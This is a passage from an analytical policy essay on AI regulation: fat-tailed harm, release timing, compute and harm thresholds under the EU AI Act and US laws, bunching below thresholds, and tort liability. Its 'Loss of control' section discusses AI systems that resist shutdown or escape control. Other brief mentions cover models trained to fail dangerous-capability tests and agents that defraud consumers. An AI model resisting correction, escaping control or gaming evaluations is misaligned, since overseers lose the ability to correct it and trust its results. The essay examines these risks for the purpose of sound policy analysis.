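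With a bell curve, a result more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs only 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021), and larger results quickly become so rare that an analyst can ignore them. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chances fall much more slowly. Suppose that, if an AI accident happens, the chance that it costs more than *x* billion dollars is 1/√*x*. A loss above $100 billion then has a 10% chance and a loss above $10 trillion a 1% chance. The expected cost of an accident is $62 billion if no accident can cost more than $1 trillion, about $630 billion if the ceiling is $100 trillion, and infinite if there is no ceiling.

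Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. His model calculates how much people would give up today for one more certain unit of consumption in a future that may include a climate disaster. Growth in consumption follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data produces a distribution with a fat tail. An extra unit of consumption also becomes exponentially more valuable as the loss in growth gets larger. However many observations people have, this value rises faster than the probability of such losses falls, so they would give up an infinite amount. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

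Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Based on a figure from studies of how people value their own lives, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, so the analysis has to cover futures in which people lose 99% of their consumption. As society values its survival more highly, the minimum falls and the result grows without limit. Weitzman argues that any other cut-off leaves the same difficulty, because the result depends on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

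William Nordhaus, who built the climate model that Pizer adapted, answered that the theorem holds only under special conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simplified version to show that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. The assumption about risk also has the strange consequence that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20.

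Nordhaus's most useful point for regulators is that the theorem concerns only the total expected loss, while the choice of policy depends on how much each policy would change that loss. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to how much to spend on asteroid defence, however much they added to the total.

Weitzman answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), arguing that the standard climate models have the same weakness. They take a damage curve fitted to small amounts of warming and apply it to extreme warming, mostly because economists are used to that curve, and other curves that fit just as well would justify much deeper emissions cuts. Nordhaus rejected Weitzman's assumption about risk because of its extreme results, yet used the same kind of assumption in his own models. This seems a fair reply, though it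 shows that both sets of numbers are fragile without showing that the pessimistic ones are right. By 2011, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus had concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

A fat tail causes trouble for each way of controlling AI risk:

- **A levy** has to be based on expected harm, so its rate depends on the ceiling. In the accident example, a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5% saves the developer $0.3 billion in levy under the lower ceiling and $3.2 billion under the higher one. Nordhaus's point applies here, because a safeguard that stops only small accidents is worth the same under both.
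- **A damages award** needs no ceiling, since a court measures the harm that happened. But the developer has to guess the size of future awards when it chooses its safeguards, and it can ignore any damages that no one could collect from it.
- **A threshold** can do without a figure for expected harm. A regulator could require, for instance, that the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar accident stay below one in 10,000. Whoever picks one in 10,000 has still made a judgement about how bad the tail is, only without writing it down.

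Fat tails are therefore a reason to make whichever instrument a government uses stricter. They don't tell the government which one to use.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Some harmful technologies are easier to replace than others. Gans (2024) notes in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that governments moved industry away from leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon after learning what harm they caused. Switching from petrol cars to electric ones has proved much harder because petrol technology was already so far ahead.

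If a release can't be undone, waiting may be better even when the release looks worthwhile on average. Suppose an AI model would bring $5 billion of benefits in its first year and $45 billion afterwards. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and will do $200 billion of harm after the first year unless the developer has withdrawn it.

| | Expected net benefit of releasing now | Expected net benefit of waiting a year |
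|---|---|---|
| Developer can withdraw the model; any danger becomes known within a year | $45.5bn | $40.5bn |
| Developer cannot withdraw it; any danger becomes known within a year, released or not | $30bn | $40.5bn |
| Developer cannot withdraw it; danger becomes known only through use | $30bn | $25bn |

In the middle row, waiting gains $10.5 billion because the developer can drop the model if it proves dangerous. In the bottom row, nobody learns anything during the year, so the delay only costs money, and that cost is irreversible too. Similarly, *Environmental Catastrophes* points out that climate damage may be permanent, but money spent on countermeasures can't be recovered either if the problem turns out to be minor.

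Two economic models of AI regulation differ on how people learn about harm, and reach nearly opposite conclusions about when to intervene.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Society learns about the risk simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

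A planner would switch a sector to the new technology only when the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster now, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the loss if it can't. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up as a disaster comes to seem less likely. In the paper's main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average, and half the affected sectors can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

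A better technology spreads more slowly because damage grows along with capability, and because delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. An appendix shows that if damage does not grow with capability, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

Private firms count only the part of the damage that falls on them, so they adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms. A yearly tax on use in each sector corrects both problems:

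τ = *m a s* (*D* − *d*) *Y* / (*r* − *g*)

- *m* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, and *a* is the yearly chance that it strikes if so.
- *s* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
- *D* − *d* is the part of the yearly damage that the firm ignores, as a multiple of its output *Y*.
- *r* − *g* is the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. Dividing by it turns a stream of growing damage into a single sum.

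In the 2.6% case, with the paper's assumed private damages, the formula gives a tax of about 45% of output for a sector where a disaster would cause yearly damage of three times output. After 20 years without a disaster, the tax falls to about 19%.

Irreversible harm does not by itself call for a ban. Taxes can achieve the first-best outcome if the government can set a different one for each sector, which requires very detailed knowledge. A single tax for all sectors works only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them. If they aren't, the government can improve on an unregulated market by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until some date. Combining this temporary ban with a single tax is generally better than either alone, but it is still a second-best substitute for taxes that vary by sector.

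### Learning through use

In Gans's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete over two periods. Either may be harmful, and people can find out only by using them. If every sector adopts A in the first period and no harm appears, people know that A is safe. If only half the sectors adopt it and no harm appears, some doubt remains. People learn nothing about a technology that no sector uses, so holding back has no value as a way of learning.

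Gans also assumes that the harm is moderate, meaning that it outweighs the benefits of a technology that has improved once but not of one that has improved twice. More research on a harmful technology can therefore be worthwhile, since it may improve the technology enough for its benefits to exceed the harm.

If A proves harmful and the government can act only against technologies with proven harm, the policies rank as follows, from worst to best:

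1. A ban on further research into A leaves people using the existing version, which does more harm than good.
2. A ban on using A stops that harm, but also rules out a later version that would be worth having.
3. A tax on A equal to its harm lets people use it only if it improves enough. But B goes untaxed while its harm is unproven, so too many people switch to it.
4. Liability does at least as well as the tax and often better, because users of B know that they will have to pay if it turns out to be harmful.

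Liability does better than the tax here only because the government is not allowed to tax unproven harm. Gans shows that, under certain assumptions about research, a tax on expected harm, including unproven harm, also leads to the best outcome. A risk levy is such a tax, so liability's advantage counts against levies only if politics or law prevents a government from charging for unproven harm.

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans |
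|---|---|---|
| How people learn about harm | Time passes | Use |
| Switching away after harm | Sometimes impossible | Always possible |
| Harm compared with benefits | Larger in every sector | Smaller once the technology has improved enough |
| What the government can tax | Expected harm | Proven harm |
| Policy that works best | A separate tax for each sector | Liability |

The first two rows matter most. Caution makes sense when knowledge comes with time and mistakes are permanent. If knowledge comes only from use and mistakes are reversible, it makes more sense to try things and pay for the damage. Gans accepts that holding a technology back has some benefit if laboratory research can reveal harm. The case for a ban also becomes stronger if the harm exceeds the benefits of even the most advanced version.

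For ordinary AI harms, such as bad advice or faulty code, Gans's assumptions seem more realistic. Developers can withdraw or repair a product, and many faults appear only when large numbers of people use it. Some uses fall in between. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

### Loss of control

The hardest case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can correct it or shut it down. If the system were capable enough, this would be irreversible, and there might be no one left to pay or receive damages.

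Neither model was built for harm that is steep, fat-tailed or irreversible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the damage is at most five times a sector's output, far less than the end of civilisation. But their formula does give a higher tax when harm is harder to reverse. If a sector is certain to get stuck after a disaster, *s* rises from one half to 1 and the tax rises from 45% to 91%. The tax also might not fall over time. Years of safe experience with weak systems are little evidence about how safe a system strong enough to resist being shut down would be, so *m* could stay the same or rise with each new generation.

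Learning through use fails for a different reason. The first clear evidence of danger could be the disaster itself. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman similarly questioned whether people could learn about the climate fast enough to correct course in time. Even a mandatory limited release is a weak test here, because having few users doesn't contain the harm if the system escapes.

This makes a strong case for restrictions before release, or even before training, because there would be no second attempt and no one to collect damages from afterwards. The case doesn't depend on the harm curve being steep. Nobody knows at what capability control would fail, and in the earlier example a cliff at an unknown point favours a price.

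A pause is worthwhile only if people learn something during it, for example by testing systems in sealed environments or studying smaller failures that developers can still reverse. If those methods reveal nothing about stronger systems, a fixed delay postpones the risk without reducing it. A restriction that lasts until a developer shows that its system is controllable avoids that problem, but it could become permanent if no test is convincing enough.

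## Designation thresholds: how they work and how they err

A designation threshold separates the AI models that a rule restricts before release from those it leaves alone. A cap of 10^25 training operations would make it illegal to train a larger model, whereas the EU's AI Act lets developers train models of any size and only sorts them into classes. How much the government controls depends on the duties attached to the higher class. An order to encrypt a model's weights fixes a safeguard level, as Weitzman's quantity instrument does. An order to publish a safety plan leaves that level to the developer, so it fixes neither a quantity nor a price.

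### The European procedure

The Act's higher class is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to enter it. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it is above the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

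Compute is one of the relevant approximations for capability, according to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, which appears alongside the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The count includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as the main training run. This partly closes the distillation loophole, because the compute that a large model uses to write training data for a small one counts towards the small model's total. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the large model.

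When the European Commission considers a model individually, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII. Some describe what went into the model, such as its data and number of parameters. Others describe what it can do, including its benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says in its published Q&A on the Act that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

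The annex also lists the number of people who use a model, because expected harm grows with use. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Article 52 sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* says the developer has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. After a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess the model.

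Developers in the higher class must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, which is probably more than complying would cost.

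### American criteria

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three states' laws therefore cover fewer models than the EU's. The strictest rules apply only to developers with about $500 million or more in revenue. New York's law originally covered distilled models and had a separate test based on $100 million of compute costs, but Maldonado notes that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

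The three states attach different duties to nearly the same definition. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), California's law covers transparency, while New York's combines incident reporting with an oversight office. Illinois adds yearly outside audits. New York's legislators had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

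California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to KPMG. The Illinois audits start a year after New York's date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is much easier than judging whether the framework is good enough.

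Illinois makes developers set a second threshold themselves. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework must state how the developer identifies models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk. Compute determines who has to write a framework, and the developer's own capability thresholds determine which models need more protection. This uses developers' knowledge of their models, but it also lets them choose thresholds that their models are unlikely to reach.

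At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would sort developers into three tiers. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, describes them as follows:

- Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its size, reports on new models and on serious safety incidents.
- A "large" developer also publishes a safety framework and hires an auditor to confirm that it follows it. Large means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years.
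- A "very large" developer must let a licensed outside body judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Here the figures are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

In August 2026 leading AI companies agreed with the White House on a voluntary scheme for government review of frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the government does not plan to publish the thresholds, and the tests for designating a "covered frontier model" may be classified. Secrecy keeps developers from aiming just below the thresholds, but it also keeps them from planning for the thresholds or checking that competitors face the same ones.

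| Law or proposal | Which models | Who carries the heaviest duties | Who can move the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission decision | Every developer of a designated model | The Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois | Over 10^26 FLOP | Developers with about $500m in revenue | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Developers above both the revenue and the spending figure | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
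| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP | Developers above either a revenue or a spending figure | A government agency would review it yearly |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The proposal would cover developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

### A trigger based on harm

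Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill with a different kind of threshold. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

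The figures in Anthropic's bill also appeared in an earlier House draft, which defined catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, Roll Call reported. That draft used the definition to say what developers' safety frameworks must cover, while Anthropic's bill uses the figures to decide which models the government may block.

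A harm trigger avoids using compute as a proxy, but somebody still has to predict the harm. It also puts more weight on how large the harm could be than on how likely it is. The government could not block a model with a 10% chance of doing $900 million of damage, but it probably could block one with a 1% chance of doing $2 billion, even though the expected harm is $90 million for the first and only $20 million for the second. One defence is that a developer can often afford to pay for the smaller loss afterwards. The list of causes is harder to defend on economic grounds, since a $5 billion loss from faulty code costs its victims as much as one from a cyberattack.

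### What a proxy's mistakes cost

Suppose 7 of the models on the market are dangerous. Designation costs $50 million per model in compliance. If the model is dangerous, the duties avert $300 million of expected harm, and otherwise they avert nothing. A regulator can choose between a low compute line and a higher one. With these invented figures:

| | Models designated | Dangerous models among them | Harm averted | Compliance cost | Net gain |
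|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low line | 20 | 5 | $1,500m | $1,000m | $500m |
| Higher line | 8 | 4 | $1,200m | $400m | $800m |
| Perfect sorting | 7 | 7 | $2,100m | $350m | $1,750m |

Designating a harmless model wastes $50 million, and missing a dangerous one gives up a net gain of $250 million. The low threshold wastes $750 million on 15 harmless models and gives up $500 million by missing two dangerous ones. The higher threshold wastes $200 million but gives up $750 million.

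The higher line does better because only one of the 12 models between the two lines is dangerous. Designating all 12 would cost $600 million and avert $300 million of harm. In general, designating a model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds the cost of the duties divided by the harm they would avert if it were. Here, that chance would have to exceed one in six. The lower line would be better if the duties averted more than $600 million per dangerous model, or if they cost less than $25 million per model.

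The same ratio helps decide who should bear the burden of proof. For duties that cost little compared with the harm, it makes sense to presume that a model is dangerous and let the developer argue otherwise, as the EU does. Blocking a release costs much more. If a block costs $200 million in lost benefits and would avert $300 million of harm from a dangerous model, it is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above two in three. This gives some support to Anthropic's idea that the government should have to prove its case to a judge, although a slow court could be disastrous if the harm is irreversible.

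A dangerous model can stay below a compute line even without distillation. Maldonado points out that newer reasoning models do much of their computing while they answer questions, which doesn't count as training. Specialised models can also stay below the line. The research group Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations and found none in biology. Article 51 wouldn't cover a specialised model even above that line, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

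Compute thresholds also cover models that have little to do with the worst risks. Epoch's list includes OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, all of which generate video. They might be useful for deception, but they seem unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen.

Even the compute figure is hard for outsiders to check. Many developers don't publish it, so Epoch often has to estimate it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch placed 33 models above the EU's threshold and thought another 22 were below it, but could not rule out that they were above. A regulator therefore has to rely on developers' reports or get access to their records.

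### Lines that go out of date

The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many companies can afford large training runs. Its median projection rises to 235 by 2030.

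The EU's lower threshold is already well below the frontier. Epoch had counted 33 models above it by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

In the worked example, if 40 more harmless models passed the low line, compliance would cost another $2 billion, turning the $500 million gain into a $1.5 billion loss. Real costs would probably grow more slowly, because one company can use much of the same testing and paperwork for all its models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models.

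The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or hardware. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of July 27 keeps the threshold at 10^25. There is no well-documented case of the Commission designating a model by individual decision.

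People who agree that a compute threshold is out of date can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If it is meant to guard against a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, it should fall as more efficient algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute. The ability stays dangerous even when better models appear, unless vaccines and other defences improve. King therefore criticises the FRONTIER Act for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

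If the purpose is to watch the newest models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold should rise over time. The AI Act tends toward this approach, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Setting the threshold at a fixed share of the largest training run's compute would also keep the number of designated models manageable. In Epoch's median projection, only about 11 of the notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the training compute of the largest.

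A rising compute threshold exempts older models from its requirements just as they become cheaper to copy and run. It seems better to let the compute threshold rise with frontier models and to use capability tests for abilities already known to be dangerous.

### Staying just below the line

Crossing a threshold costs about the same whether a developer passes it by 1% or by a factor of ten. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations, a developer would like to use 1.2 × 10^25, and stopping at the threshold would reduce its profit by $10 million. If designation costs $50 million, the developer will stop at the threshold. The public then gets a model with one-sixth less training compute and none of the safeguards that designation would have required. When many firms do this, they cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching.

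The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and far fewer just above. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost society about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely in response.

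We can infer little about AI from those percentages, but AI developers have the same incentive to stay below a threshold. Avoidance could be a worse problem with AI because a developer can reduce its training compute with little loss of capability, either through distillation or by having the model do more computing when it answers questions. A French firm that stops at 49 workers really is smaller.

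Leading AI developers have less reason to bunch just below a threshold. Epoch's projections assume that the largest training runs grow 4.6 times a year, so a developer that kept its runs the same size for two years would end up using about a twentieth of the leader's compute. Few companies competing for first place would accept that to save $50 million. Bunching is more likely among developers slightly behind the leaders, and their models may still be dangerous.

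There is no good evidence yet that AI developers bunch just below thresholds. Epoch's list has several models at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations, barely above the EU's threshold. But the list ends before the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, so those developers had less to gain by staying below it.

Revenue thresholds have the same problem, though a company would have to turn down sales to stay under one. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to companies that exceed both a revenue and a spending figure, so a company can avoid them by staying below either one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) addresses a similar jump in duties elsewhere in the AI Act. It extends some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, because companies that outgrow the small-firm category suddenly face the rules for large firms. This mostly moves the jump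 to a larger company size. Increasing duties in several small steps would give companies less reason to stay below any one threshold.

### Filters, revisions, capability tests and company size

Danger rises gradually with most of the things a regulator can measure, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts this in its comments on California's draft report on frontier models. But it argues that governments set numerical thresholds in every other field, and that thresholds keep rules proportionate and narrow.

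A compute line also works much better as a first filter. Suppose every model above the low line in the example has to take a $5 million test, and only the models that prove dangerous carry the full duties. If the test is accurate, the regulator spends $100 million on testing 20 models and $250 million on duties for the 5 dangerous ones, for a net gain of $1,150 million. The higher line without a test gains $800 million. If the test misses one of the five dangerous models, the net gain falls to $900 million, and if it misses two, to $650 million, which is less than the higher line gains alone.

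A filter can be wide because testing each model it catches costs little. If a still lower line caught 60 models, including all 7 dangerous ones, testing would cost $300 million and the net gain would rise to $1,450 million. The EU's procedure works partly as a filter, since a developer whose model is above the line can try to show that the model doesn't belong in the higher class.

Whether thresholds are revised periodically depends on who has the power to revise them, though the Commission's slow progress shows that having the power may not be enough. A 2025 bill in the US Congress would have made revision harder still. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new compute definition, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Anthropic's framework would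 have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against giving the agency too much discretion. Even with annual review, 4.6-fold yearly growth would take a threshold from half the compute of the largest training run to about a ninth of the largest run's compute a year later.

Capability tests deal with the distillation problem directly, because they measure a model's abilities regardless of how it got them. Maldonado wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. King would keep the compute threshold but also count a model as a frontier model if it scored high enough on any of several benchmarks. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

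Tests can't be applied as early as compute thresholds, because a developer usually knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. If a model could escape control during training, a test after training would come too late. According to the AI Act's recital, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after its release. Developers can also bunch below a test score. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is a good way to stay below the threshold, but training it to fail the particular questions in the test would leave the danger in place. These problems are good reasons to use compute and tests together, with either one enough to trigger duties.

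The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than individual models. American regulators already do this in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Revenue and research spending are easier to audit than capability, and a company's status changes less often than its list of models. Duties on the company can also cover a model that it uses internally and never releases.

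But a company's size is an even less reliable proxy for danger than compute. King notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it has any revenue, and so fall outside the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. He would count a developer as very large if it passes the threshold for either spending or revenue. That would cover the research company, but not a small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's. A regulator could cover the small company only by testing the model itself.

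## Liability: paying for harm after it happens

A small company that copies a dangerous model can stay below every compute and revenue threshold, but it can't avoid liability that way. If the model hurts someone, the victim can sue, and no agency has to predict which models will be dangerous. But the developer pays only if victims find the right company, win their case and can collect the money.

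### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in 1984 on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability often does better on the first point. Suppose a precaution would avert $100 million of expected harm at each of two AI developers, but would cost one $20 million and the other $200 million because it would have to rebuild its service. A regulator that can't tell the two apart has to require the precaution from both or from neither.

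| | First developer takes the precaution | Second developer takes it | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate for both | Yes | Yes | −$20m |
| Liability for all the harm | Yes | No | $80m |
| Liability, but only 15% of harm leads to payment | No | No | $0 |

Under full liability, each developer compares its own cost of taking the precaution with the $100 million it would otherwise expect to pay in damages, so only the first developer takes it. If developers paid for only 15% of the harm, the first would be spending $20 million to save $15 million. The precaution would be worth buying only if it expected to pay for at least 20% of the harm.

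The mandate does badly here because the precaution costs one developer so much more than the other. If it cost the second developer $110 million, requiring both to take it would gain $70 million, which is nearly as good as full liability and much better than liability at 15%.

Developers know more than regulators about their own models, which is one reason *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives for keeping tort law even where regulation exists. An agency may still know more about some risks, for instance because it can compare incidents across companies or has intelligence about who is trying to steal a model.

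A payment rate of 15% is plausible. If victims discover 60% of the time that AI was involved, identify the model in half of those cases and win half of the lawsuits that follow, the developer pays for 15% of the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone who loses a bank password to an AI-assisted thief may never learn that the thief used AI. A court could in principle correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. But it would have to estimate how many victims never sued, and Weil notes that American courts have long required malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages.

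Inability to pay weakens deterrence in a similar way, since a developer can ignore damages beyond what it owns.

The cost of running a liability system depends on how many people each accident harms. Suppose that inspecting 50 models costs $2 million each, or $100 million in total. If two or three of the models cause an accident and each accident leads to one lawsuit costing $10 million, litigation costs only $20 million to $30 million. But if one of the accidents instead leads to 1,000 separate lawsuits costing $200,000 each, those lawsuits cost $200 million, twice as much as the inspections.

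Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between two parties, while hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation. AI can cause harms similar to both. An agent that wipes one company's servers resembles the typical accident, whereas a model that makes fraud slightly easier everywhere is more like air pollution.

### What a victim has to prove

In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused an injury.

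The duty of care is broad for physical harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people they foreseeably put at risk, or damage those people's property, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower for financial loss and emotional distress. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a consumer. If a human had done it, the consumer could sue for fraud. But the agent is not a legal person, and its developer had no duty to protect the consumer from a purely financial loss, so nobody is liable. Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law would forbid a person to do.

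Courts decide whether a developer breached its duty by looking at statutes, expert opinion and the industry's usual practice. Developers can therefore easily avoid liability where that practice is weak. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer who runs all the standard tests before a release will probably escape liability if someone then tricks the model into running a huge scam, even if the engineers knew that their safeguards might fail.

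Proving a breach is also expensive, because the company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned, as when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. The developer could still defend itself, but the victim would not need an expert to explain what went wrong during training. That should let victims settle for more.

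Liability leaves another gap because victims have to prove causation. Civil courts usually require them to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a better filter would have stopped 40% of attacks, no individual victim can meet that standard, and the developer pays nothing for the harm the filter would have prevented. If the filter would have stopped 60%, every victim can meet the standard, and the developer pays for all the harm.

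When a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, the criminal's act may break the legal link between the developer and the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that it usually does so only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned about misuse so often that they would struggle to argue that it was. Courts can still refuse such claims for policy reasons, and states have differed on whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. Congress settled much of that question in 2005 by shielding gun makers from liability for crimes committed with their products, and it could shield AI developers in the same way.

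### Whether the developer should have built the model at all

A court hearing a negligence case looks mostly at how the defendant carried out an activity and seldom considers whether the activity was worth the risk. If a large SUV hits a pedestrian, Weil observes, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth making. Similarly, the lawyers in an AI case would argue about tests and filters, but probably not about whether anyone should have trained a model whose abilities its developer poorly understood.

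This is why, in the first worked example, a developer could release a model worth $30 million under a negligence rule even though its full social cost was $35 million. A court could try to weigh the costs and benefits of the whole release, but it would need to know what the model was worth to all of its users.

Negligence also gives developers little reason to invent new precautions. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million developing a better way to contain its agents, which would prevent $30 million of the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the laboratory would save $30 million in damages. Under negligence, a court is unlikely to blame the laboratory for lacking a technique that doesn't exist yet, so developing it saves the laboratory nothing. A court may expect the laboratory to use the technique once it exists.

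American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and this rule could apply to AI. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, and how valuable and how common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they expect courts to hesitate because they rarely add to the list of such activities. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession. That would probably protect a company that publishes its model's weights more than one that runs the model on its own servers.

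Products liability, a second route, mixes strict and negligence-like rules and applies only if a court treats the AI system as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot app could be a product, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. The case then settled, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan adds that products liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. It therefore excludes stolen weights, many open-source releases and models that a company uses only internally.

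### How much work liability can do

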